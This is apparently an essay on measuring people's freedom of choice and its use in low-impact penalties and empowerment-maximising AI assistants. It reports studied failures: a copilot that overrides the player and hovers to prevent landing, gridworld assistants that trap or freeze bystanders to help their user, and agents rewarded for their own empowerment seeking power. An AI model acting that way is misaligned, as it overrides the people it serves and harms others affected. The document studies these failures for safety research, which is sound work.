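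The independence condition fails here. A menu containing only a train ranks equal to one containing only a blue car, because neither offers a choice. Independence requires them to stay equal when a red car is added to both, but the first menu now offers two ways to travel, while the second offers only one, in two colours.

The number of states an AI counts depends on how finely its model describes the world. If the model records the position of every brick, a pile of bricks may account for millions of states and a clinic for only a few. An AI that valued options by counting states would then protect brick arrangements far more carefully than access to medical care.

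Basteck and Lojkine partly fix this by treating two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference he or she might have. The red and blue cars then count as one option for people who could never care about colour, and as two for anyone who might. This seems right, but it requires deciding which preferences are possible before counting the options.

They also give a reason for counting options when nobody knows what a person wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, a menu contains three of them, and every ranking of the ten is equally likely. The person's favourite is then on the menu with probability 3/10. They also prove that, when preferences are random in this way, a longer menu gives the person a better chance of an outcome near the top of the ranking. So counting is sensible when we know nothing about a person's preferences, but we rarely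 know nothing.

### Good options and dreadful ones

Foster adapts an example from Sen in which one menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting options ranks the two menus equally. Sen objected that three dreadful options don't offer as much freedom as three good ones, because freedom matters to people as a chance to live in ways they have reason to value. Foster adds that if information about people's preferences is available, supporters of anonymity have to explain why a measure of freedom should ignore it.

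The philosopher Ian Carter answers that this confuses how much freedom people have with how much that freedom is worth to them. Someone with three dreadful options has as much freedom as someone with three good ones, but gets less from it. Carter argues that freedom also has what he calls non-specific value, which doesn't depend on the value of any particular option. One reason is that people don't know which options will turn out to matter. Ben may have no interest in the park this year but want to go there next year because he has a dog by then.

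This is a good reason for an AI not to remove options just because it thinks they are worthless, but a weaker reason for giving every option the same weight. Carter avoids the problem of near-duplicates by measuring how far people's possible actions extend in space and time, instead of counting named options. But physical extent is a poor guide to importance. The philosopher Charles Taylor pointed out that traffic lights in London interfered with people's movements far more often than a ban on religious worship did in communist Albania, and nobody concluded that Albanians were freer.

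Most economists would take the opposite extreme and value a menu by its best item. Parikh (2025) uses this rule in *A Model for the Capability Approach* to measure what a public service adds to someone's capabilities. A new bus line raises the best outcome that a person without a car can reach, but does little for someone who has a car. The rule accounts well for quality, and near-duplicates don't matter because a second copy of the best item adds nothing.

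The best-item rule values a set of options by its best item alone, so the other options add nothing. Foster describes Jill, a graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. Under this rule, she is equally well off whether she can choose from a wide range of occupations or only that one. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) distinguishes the instrumental role of freedom, as a way of getting something else, from its intrinsic value. The best-item rule covers only the instrumental role, and only for someone who is already certain what they want.

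### Uncertain tastes

Jill might change her mind. If she could come to prefer teaching, then having teaching on the menu is worth something to her today, even if she ends up as an engineer. The economist David Kreps gave this idea its standard form in 1979. A person chooses a menu now, finds out later what they want, and then picks the best item. The value of menu A is

V(A) = Σⱼ pⱼ · max over a in A of uⱼ(a)

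Each j is a taste the person may turn out to have, pⱼ is its probability, and uⱼ(a) is how good item a would be for someone with that taste. Foster explains that Kenneth Arrow later proposed this quantity as a measure of freedom.

In Foster's example, Kamala likes films with dancing on half of her evenings and films with fights on the other half. The numbers show how much she would enjoy three films:

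| Film | On a dance evening | On a fight evening |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| A little of each | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fights | −3 | 3 |

Each film alone has an expected value of 0. The dance film and the fight film together are worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, since she can pick whichever suits the evening. Adding the mixed film leaves the value at 4 because she would never choose it.

This depends on the order of events. If Kamala had to pick a film before knowing her mood, the mixed film would be the safe choice, with a worst result of 0 instead of −3 or −5. People often have to make major decisions, such as which career to train for, before they know how they will feel about them. An AI that assumed they could always wait might count removing the safe option as no loss.

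In the formula, only the product of pⱼ and uⱼ affects the value, so doubling the stakes of a taste has the same effect as doubling its probability. A rare need can therefore deserve as much weight as a common wish, but someone has to specify both the stakes and the probabilities.

### Attainable utility as the value of a menu

Averaging attainable utility over many reward functions gives a formula of the same form. An agent in state s can follow various policies, and each policy π produces some pattern of future states. Let x_π(y) be the expected number of steps that end in state y, with later steps discounted. If reward function Rᵢ pays Rᵢ(y) for each step that ends in y, the value of the policy is

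Vᵢ^π(s) = Σ_y Rᵢ(y) · x_π(y)

The attainable utility for Rᵢ is the highest such value that any policy can achieve. Let M(s) be the set of all patterns that the agent can produce from s. The average over reward functions with weights pᵢ is then

Σᵢ pᵢ · max over x in M(s) of Σ_y Rᵢ(y) · x(y)

This is Kreps's formula, with M(s) as the menu, each pattern of future states as an item, and each reward function as a taste the agent might later have. AUP also values what the agent can do by the best item under each reward function, but it compares these values one reward function at a time instead of averaging them.

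The choice of reward functions, even a random one, therefore expresses a judgement about which tastes matter. Suppose an agent can move to any of m states and stay there, and each reward function gives every state a random number between 0 and 1, as in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues. The highest of m such numbers is m/(m + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Averaging over random reward functions thus ranks these sets of options only by size, although each extra option adds less than the one before.

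Foster reports a similar result for Arrow's measure. If all preference orderings are equally likely, and the utility of an item is the number of items it beats or ties with, the measure ranks menus by counting their items, exactly as Pattanaik and Xu do. Foster takes this as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. For AUP, it means that random goals give equal weight to a brick's position and a person's health unless the description of states already favours one of them.

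The units of the reward functions also matter. Multiplying one auxiliary reward by ten has the same effect as making that goal ten times as likely. AUP's scaling corrects only for a change of units that affects all goals equally, not for one goal having larger rewards than the others.

### The ramp under different rules

We can use these rules to value Ben's options instead of the robot's. Suppose, for simplicity, that Ben makes at most one trip a day, so he has five options: the clinic, the library, work, the park or staying in. Each day he wants exactly one of them. Out of ten days, he wants to stay in on two, go to the library on three, go to work on three, go to the clinic on one and go to the park on one. Getting what he wants is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

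If the robot blocks the ramp, Ben can only stay in. Ana loses nothing, so the deviation d is half of Ben's loss. If the robot uses the shed, d is 0.

| Rule | Ben's menu, ramp clear | Ben's menu, ramp blocked | d for the ramp | Robot uses the shed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the options | 5 | 1 | 2 | β is above 0.05 |
| Best option, when he is known to want the library | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | β is above 0.2 |
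| Best option, when he is known to want to stay in | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Expected best option, with his own tastes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | β is above 0.25 |
| Expected best option, with random tastes | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.17 | β is above 0.6 |

The thresholds for β aren't comparable between rows, because the rules use different units. But nearly every rule, even a crude count, can steer the robot to the shed. None of the penalties based on the robot's own abilities could do this in the original example. So in this case, it matters more whose options the AI measures than how it values them.

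The exception is the best-option rule on a day when Ben would rather stay in. Kreps's formula counts the harm of shutting him in if the robot allows for the chance that he will change his mind. A robot that was certain he would not change his mind would still see no harm in shutting him in.

The choice of rule matters more when every action leaves someone worse off. Suppose the robot had to block the path to either the clinic or the park. Counting options gives a loss of one either way. Random tastes also give equal losses, of about 0.03. Ben's own tastes, as described above, give a loss of 0.1 for each, since he wants each place on one day in ten. If reaching the clinic on a day when he needs it is worth 10, the losses become 1 for the clinic and 0.1 for the park. A robot could not have learned this difference only by watching how often Ben went to each place.

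### Combining variety and value

Fayard and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for both the variety and the quality of a person's options. Each option is a point with a score on each dimension of the person's life, such as health or mobility. Dominated options, which another option matches or beats on every dimension, add nothing to the measure. For instance, someone who can walk to work gains no freedom from being able to hop there on one leg.

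They illustrate the measure with three menus of options scored on two dimensions. An option's value v is the sum of its two scores. Menu A has one option, (10, 3). Menu B has eight modest options, running from (1, 8) to (8, 1). Menu C has two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

A ranks first when each set is valued by its best option, with 13 against 12 for C and 9 for B. Fayard and colleagues contrast this with a very demanding standard, which values a set by the highest level up to which a person can get every possible combination of scores, or something at least as good on both dimensions. B ranks first by this standard, with 7 against 5 for C and 3 for A.

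Their compromise looks at the whole region of points that the menu's options match or beat, and adds up the value of those points:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

The integral runs over that region, and the function φ sets how much extra weight higher values get. Squaring the values brings the result closer to the best-option rule, while taking their square root makes variety matter more.

| Function φ | Menu A | Menu B | Menu C | Winner |
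|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value unchanged | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
| Value squared | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |
| Square root of value | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 | B |

Each menu scores highest once. The mathematics guarantees, among other good properties, that a real expansion of someone's options always raises the score, but it doesn't determine φ. Fayard and colleagues want φ to reflect how each person regards freedom, but leave how to find this out to future work. Their general method also has to go through every combination of undominated options, and 20 such options have more than a million combinations.

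An impact penalty based on this measure would need v and φ for everyone affected. It would suit a city planner comparing two bus networks better than a robot with a few seconds to decide where to put down its load.

### Sugden's doubts about preferences

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that preferences are a sound basis for valuing opportunity. People's choices often depend on how someone presents the options, so a person may have no settled ranking on which to base a measure. Sugden thinks opportunity is still good for such a person, because it lets them get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent.

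Kreps allows for many possible tastes, but this only partly meets the concern, because somebody still has to list the tastes and weight them. Sugden values opportunity partly as room for individuality, where people can develop in ways that nobody, including themselves, foresaw. A list of foreseeable tastes will leave out those developments, and Sugden concludes that nobody can fully measure this part of the value of opportunity.

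If one menu contains everything on another and something more, it offers at least as much opportunity, whatever the person's tastes. Foster shows that this is the only comparison that holds for every possible preference. This comparison is enough to rank the shed above the ramp, because blocking the ramp takes away four of Ben's options and gives him nothing new. It can't determine how much task reward the robot should give up for his sake, or whether the clinic matters more than the park.

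### Nussbaum's list

A more direct way to decide which options matter is to list them. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum holds that every government should secure at least a minimum of each for all its citizens, and that plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. The entries are deliberately general so that each society can work out the details.

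Such a list resolves several of the problems with counting. It doesn't include red and blue cars or arrangements of bricks. It also protects people who have stopped wanting something because they never had a chance of getting it. But a list of headings gives no way to rank two sets of options that both meet all the minimums. And because Nussbaum rejects trade-offs below the minimum, her list works better as a constraint than as a weighted penalty.

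Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list of capabilities. He objects to theorists drawing up one final list for every purpose without public discussion. He does not object to all lists and, as Foster notes, he contributed to the Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income. The right list depends on its purpose, and people's views about what matters can change as they argue about it.

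With a fixed list of capabilities, an AI's designers know what to build and others can check their work, but the list may impose one group's priorities on everyone who encounters the AI. Leaving the list to public discussion respects those people, but until that discussion happens, the designers will in practice make the choice themselves, perhaps without noticing.

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns has proposed a procedure for drawing up a list of capabilities. Those who make the list should state it openly, defend it, and explain how they drew it up. Its level of detail should suit its purpose. For practical uses, they should first write an ideal list, ignoring limits on data and money, and then a shorter one that they can apply. The list should leave out nothing important, and no entry should be reducible to another.

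The two-stage approach seems particularly useful for impact penalties. For a robot that works on pavements, the ideal list might include getting medical care, keeping a job and seeing friends. The working list might cover only clear doorways, step-free routes and audible crossing signals, which the robot's sensors can detect. Comparing the two lists would show that the robot does nothing to protect, for example, a shopkeeper's trade, which would be much harder to notice from the working list alone.

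A list also has to exclude some options. Parikh points out that teaching someone to pick locks increases their abilities but endangers householders. An AI that protected every option equally would lose reward for taking away a burglar's tools. Designers can't avoid this by counting options or by valuing them using random preferences, because neither method accounts for the harm to victims.

### Whether impact can be free of human values

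AI safety researchers have had their own version of this argument. Many hoped low impact would be easier to define than good behaviour. If so, designers could first build an AI that does a small task without causing damage, and teach it human values later. The standard example is an AI that makes an exact copy of a strawberry and otherwise leaves the world alone.

Stuart Armstrong, who had once proposed measuring impact by air pressure and stock prices, argues that this order can't work for a very powerful AI. Such an AI is bound to affect the world, so it has to decide which effects are large or dangerous, and that depends on what people care about. Suppose its work slightly shifts the Earth's balance and changes the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison, but nobody would want the AI to kill people to correct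 the orbits. If the AI built powerful machines to copy the strawberry, it would also have to decide who, if anyone, could use them afterwards.

Armstrong concludes that an AI able to make all these trade-offs safely would need to know so much about human values that little would remain to be taught. Critics agree that it would need some knowledge of human values, but not that it would need this much. A good personal assistant doesn't know everything an employer values, and asks when a decision is unusual. An AI could perhaps learn which actions most people consider uncontroversial and take only those, which seems easier than learning one person's preferences in every detail. Armstrong replies that even harmless-looking actions have good and bad effects, so the AI has to know both to judge whether the balance is acceptable.

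Krakovna also doubted that a useful impact measure could be free of values. She worried mainly that a value-free measure would respond to things like heat and the positions of air molecules. She thought an impact measure only has to be easier to design than a system that learns human values in general, so freedom from values was not important in itself. An AI might learn enough about human values by examining a room that people have already arranged to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking round it. Alternatively, designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on the AI to generalise.

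Turner disagreed about the air molecules, arguing that AUP measures the agent's ability to pursue goals, not how much the world changes. Like his conjecture about catastrophes, this argument supports using random goals to detect grabs for power, but not to identify which smaller losses matter to people.

The work on freedom of choice supports Krakovna's position. Under Foster's version of the theorem, a value-free measure that treats all single options alike and meets two mild conditions can only count options, count them up to a ceiling, or rank all menus equally. Even then, people have to use their values to decide what counts as a separate option.

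However, the same work suggests that designers may need much less than a full account of those values. To keep the robot off the ramp, they need to know that people must be able to leave their homes, but not whether Ben prefers the library to the park. If they leave both open to him, he can decide for himself.

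## Algorithms that estimate another agent's options

To leave a person's options open, a robot needs a way to tell which options they have. Several research groups have written algorithms that estimate what another agent can do. Most are designed for AI assistants, which try to give a person as much choice or influence as possible. A low-impact AI only has to avoid taking options away, and some of the assistants' worst faults come from trying to do more than that.

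### Empowerment in bits

Most of these algorithms build on empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel. A person's actions are the message that goes in, and the later state of the world is what comes out. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state s as

Emp(s) = max over p of I(A; S_T | s)

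A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state that follows them, and p is any way of choosing the actions at random. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about S_T. Its maximum over p is called the channel capacity.

A lift has two buttons, one for the street and one for the roof. If both buttons work and a person presses each half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about where the lift will go. Knowing which button the person pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons lead to the street, empowerment is 0. If the buttons lead to different places but the lift breaks down one time in ten, whichever button the person presses, the uncertainty about the outcome is 1.37 bits. Knowing the button reduces this to 0.47 bits, so empowerment is 0.9 bits.

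When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can bring about. It therefore ranks sets of options exactly as counting does, and it too ignores whether the options are useful to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a board of seven switches that help with none of them. If a robot makes the switches work but blocks the way to every goal, the person can produce 8³ = 512 different histories in three steps, which is 9 bits. If the robot freezes the switches and opens the way to the goals, the person can reach any goal but can produce only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore make the switches work and block the goals.

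Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, in worlds with a limited number of states, high empowerment guarantees an agent some ability to adapt to a reward function it learns about later, provided that the possible rewards don't favour some states over others. If they do, a highly empowered agent may be unable to adapt at all. Counting options requires much the same assumption about tastes. Heitzig and Potham add that channel capacity doesn't account for people's limited rationality.

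### The ramp in bits

For a low-impact AI, the deviation can be the average loss of empowerment:

d = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(Empᵢ(s′) − Empᵢ(s), 0)

In the baseline state s′, the ramp is clear and Ben has his usual five options for the day, so his empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In s, the state after the robot's action, the ramp is blocked and his empowerment is 0. Ana loses nothing, so d is 1.16.

Many recent methods replace this maximum with effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain peak. The hiker could take many different trails, so potential empowerment is high, but effective empowerment is high only if the hiker takes different trails on different occasions.

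Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because the AI can learn it from what people do, but it can miss the loss of an option that someone always uses. In the last row of this table, Ben goes to the library every day:

| Measure | Ben's bits, ramp clear | Ben's bits, ramp blocked | d for the ramp | Robot uses the shed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2.32 | 0 | 1.16 | β is above 0.09 |
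| Effective empowerment, with his usual mix of days | 2.17 | 0 | 1.09 | β is above 0.09 |
| Effective empowerment, if he always goes to the library | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

If anyone can predict what Ben will do, his actions carry no information, so blocking the ramp can't reduce the amount they carry. A penalty should therefore use the maximum information his actions could carry, or at least test what would happen if people acted differently from usual. Even then, the penalty would treat the clinic and the park alike, as a simple count would, because Ben would lose 0.32 bits if he lost access to either one.

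### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c · Emp_human

R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. The assistant doesn't need to know the person's goal. If heavy objects block a corridor, it should clear a path rather than carry the person to wherever it guesses they are going. In another example, a robot operates several doors. Opening a door that is too small for the person adds nothing to their empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to the same place. The measure can therefore account for a person's size, which is a conversion factor, and for duplicate options.

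They tested this in a gridworld where blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. The rival assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached it:

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
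| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this but was slower. From the centre, the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant chose between two possible goals, one of which was correct.

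Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for an assistant that learns while someone is playing a game, so Du and colleagues used a faster proxy. From each state, the program simulates several random sequences of actions and calculates the variance of the final positions. The variance measures how far apart the outcomes are instead of how many there are, so two distant places can score higher than five nearby ones.

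In the user study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They shared the controls with a copilot program that couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on the proxy and 50 with one trained without it. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the proxy copilot and 17% with the other. They also reported that the proxy copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control at 4.7 out of 7 with the proxy copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

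When Du and colleagues set the weight on the proxy too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the flight, so an assistant that values open possibilities above all has a reason to prevent it. People often give up options on purpose, and they would not want an assistant to discourage them from doing so. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a later paper on the same approach, gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday.

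A low-impact AI can avoid this fault if it counts only losses and uses a suitable baseline. If the copilot had done nothing, the player would still have tried to land, so the copilot shouldn't lose reward when the player lands. A starting-state baseline would penalize the copilot for the landing and again give it a reason to hover.

### Learning from a person's actions

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random simulations with a method that learns from experience. The method estimates the probability of each later state both with and without knowing what the person just did. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If a soup is four times as likely to be ready later given that the cook has just added an onion, the reward for that outcome is 2 bits.

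The method trains neural networks to produce three lists of numbers, called representations, instead of calculating these probabilities directly. One describes the current state with both agents' actions, another describes the current state with only the assistant's action, and the third describes a later state. Training makes each of the first two match the third when the later state actually followed. The difference in how closely they match it gives the logarithm, apart from a constant that does not affect which behaviour is best. These representations are successor representations, meaning they encode which states are likely to come next.

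With two blocks in the gridworld, this method eventually did about as well as Assistance via Empowerment, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it earned far more reward, and the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their simulated human was a program trained by imitation. The scores in three kitchens were:

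| Kitchen | Successor representations | Inferring the reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another. It did this even though a different pot was nearly full, because adding to the pot the human had chosen gave the human's actions more influence.

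These results show that an assistant can estimate influence from images in a fairly complex game, but no real people took part. The assistant also has to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error. At the gate, it would have to block the ramp to learn how that affects Ben, unless it trained in a simulation first. Because it measures effective empowerment, it could miss the harm to him altogether if he always did the same thing.

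### When inferring goals works better

Household tasks seem to favour goal inference. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) presents a helper for simulated flats where a person might be setting a table, stocking a fridge or doing another chore, with 661 possible goals in all. The helper keeps 20 guesses about the person's goal and discards those that don't fit the person's next action. It then looks for a step that would help under many of the remaining guesses. For instance, if it can't tell which table the person is setting, it hands them the plates.

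A helper that already knew the goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning the person took 2.29 times as long alone as with the helper. NOPA came closest to this speedup, and a method based on empowerment did much worse. However, the empowerment method was simplified and never calculated a channel capacity. At each time step, it picked 20 goals at random, ignoring what the person had done, and worked on the step most common among those goals. Ten people also tried NOPA, but not the empowerment method.

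The comparison is good evidence that a helper should watch what people do, and weaker evidence against empowerment. In Overcooked, inferring the reward did worse than the successor-representation method in every kitchen. Goal inference seems to work well when the list of possible goals is right and the person's actions reveal which goal they have.

For a low-impact AI, speed matters less than its effect on the goals a person isn't currently pursuing. A robot that correctly inferred that Ben was going to the library could still block his way to the park. NOPA includes something like an impact penalty, because its helper loses value for moving objects from their original places and returns objects that turn out not to be needed. Without this rule, the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes. But the rule protects the arrangement of the flat, which may not be what its occupant needs.

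### Language models that leave decisions open

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to programming assistants. The method takes finished programs and picks a random point in each. A language model then finds the longest stretch of text after that point whose probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to suggest that stretch and stop. The assistant should therefore write the routine parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

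In simulations with another language model playing the programmer, this nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with a more conventionally trained assistant. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and they deleted less of what they accepted from the new assistant. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

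The method is only loosely connected to empowerment. It estimates how predictable the programmer's next words are, which sets an upper limit on how much those words can influence the result, but it doesn't measure which programs the person could still write afterwards. The user study also used a lenient threshold, allowing suggestions with a probability of only about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulations. The study therefore supports suggesting less and stopping earlier, but it doesn't test whether people kept more options.

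Even so, this restraint is closer to low impact than the hovering copilot was. The assistant leaves a choice alone because the person may want to make it, and it has no reason to stop them from choosing. However, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that training assistants for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment.

It also matters whose influence the designers measure. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used effective empowerment to estimate how capable an AI agent is, so an AI trained to raise that estimate would be seeking power for itself.

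### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can empower its user by disempowering someone else. This risk is easy to miss if the empowerment calculation leaves other people out. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an "altruistic" agent maximises the empowerment of one chosen agent while assuming that all the others do nothing.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured the effect on bystanders. (An earlier version of the study had the title *When Empowerment Disempowers*.) They generated 400 small gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside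 an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others, it built a narrow gap and stayed in it. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as a nuisance. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves randomly, so freezing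 the bystander brings less benefit.

These percentages combine harm with failure to help, and a low-impact AI is responsible only for the harm. The two are combined because the study compares the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant never moved it. An assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out, so this counts as disempowerment in the study. Under the inaction baseline, the trained assistant took nothing away. Freezing someone who could otherwise have moved is a loss under either comparison.

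Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

Summing has two drawbacks for a low-impact AI. It lets a gain of two bits for the user make up for a loss of one bit for the bystander. It also rewards the assistant for giving the bystander more options than they would have had without it, even at the user's expense. A penalty on each bystander's losses has neither drawback and would probably take less away from the user, though Yang and colleagues did not test one.

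### Counting only the losses

Alamdari and colleagues did design a version that counts only losses. Their basic method gives an agent an extra reward when it finishes its task:

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, not a baseline, and r₁ is the agent's own reward. Each V is a value function that somebody else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

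They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents need the only key to a factory. When both agents act at the same time, a version of the formula uses the other agent's rewards instead of its future value. With α₁ at 1, the caring agent behaves in one of three ways:

| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
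| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The caring agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so a very small coefficient is enough to make it return the key. By waiting, it loses 8 and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so it waits only if it gives the other agent more weight than itself. In another experiment, where the agents took turns, a large coefficient also made the caring agent carry extra materials to the factory for the next agent.

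Alamdari and colleagues count only losses by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Taking away the key still reduces the agent's reward, but improving on the starting state adds no reward. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent using the basic formula moves the doll closer to most of the others, while one using the loss-only formula leaves it in place because moving it would make one of them worse off.

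If Ana and Ben are equally likely to use the building next, the loss-only formula gives an average loss of 0.4 from blocking the ramp, the same as the earlier calculation with Ben's own tastes. However, comparing everything with the starting state would also hold the robot responsible for losses that other people cause.

Alamdari and colleagues mention another version that comes closer to protecting capabilities. It rewards the acting agent for finishing in a state where other agents can still start their "options". In reinforcement learning, an option can mean a ready-made plan and the states from which an agent can start it. For example, Ben can start the plan "go to the clinic" only if the ramp is clear. A robot using this version would need to know what each plan requires, but not how much Ben values it.

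### What the robot has to know about people

Avoiding the need to infer goals doesn't free these methods from needing information about people. The table lists what each one requires and which conversion factors it could take into account:

| Method | What it must know | Conversion factors it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | What the person can do and where it leads | Obstacles and physical abilities, if the simulation includes them |
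| Myers and colleagues | What the person did and what followed | Any that affected outcomes during training |
| Puig and colleagues | Possible goals and how people pursue them | Those built into its model of how the person plans |
| Ellis and colleagues | Text that people have written | Almost none, since it doesn't model what the user can do |
| Yang and colleagues, joint version | The actions open to the user and each bystander | Obstacles, and physical abilities if people's actions differ |
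| Alamdari and colleagues | How others might value each final state, or what their plans require | Any that the designers build into those values or plans |

The experiments mostly involved physical obstacles, which are the easiest conversion factors to simulate. Even these require the right assumptions about each person. If a robot wrongly assumed that Ben could climb stairs, its simulation would show no loss to him from blocking the ramp. Simulating a social factor, such as a guard who turns some people away, would require a model of how the guard treats each person. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as ways to obtain realistic value functions, but leave the problem open.

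## A measure of human power across a population

Yang and colleagues tried adding up people's empowerment. A sum like theirs would stay at 4.64 bits if the robot blocked Ben's ramp but raised Ana's options from five to 25. They gave both people equal weight and remarked that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. By contrast, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives more weight to a further loss when a person has less power.

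The measure has four main levels. C is a person's chance of attaining one goal, I combines these chances across all of that person's goals, P combines the results across people, and L combines them across future moments. In the basic proposal, the robot's only aim is to increase L. It has no other task to which an impact penalty is added, and it doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that such an AI would be useful as well as safe.

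### One goal

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they might want, such as all the states with Ben at the library. C is 1 if the person has already attained the goal, and 0 if the world has reached a final state without it. Otherwise

C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount for delay. The average E assumes that the person acts as someone with this goal would, that other people act as the robot predicts, and that the robot does what it is really going to do.

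The assumption about the robot is an important change from relative reachability, which treats a blocked ramp as nearly clear as long as the robot could clear it. Under C, the ramp counts as blocked for Ben if the robot will never move the materials on it. C also corrects a fault of effective empowerment, which showed no loss if Ben always went to the library. C is his chance of success if he had the goal, so losing access to the park counts as a loss even if he has never been there.

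Heitzig and Potham derive this from a few conditions. C may depend only on how likely each course of events is, must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and must be below 1 until the person attains the goal. These conditions and some technical ones lead to a formula like the one in expected utility theory, but leave two of the formula's functions unspecified. The researchers use the simplest functions that work, which they call a pragmatic choice.

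### One person

A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

with the sum running over all possible goals. Take Ben's five places as his goals and ignore delay. C is 1 for each of them while the ramp is clear, so blocking it lowers I from 2.32 bits to 0, just as it lowered his empowerment.

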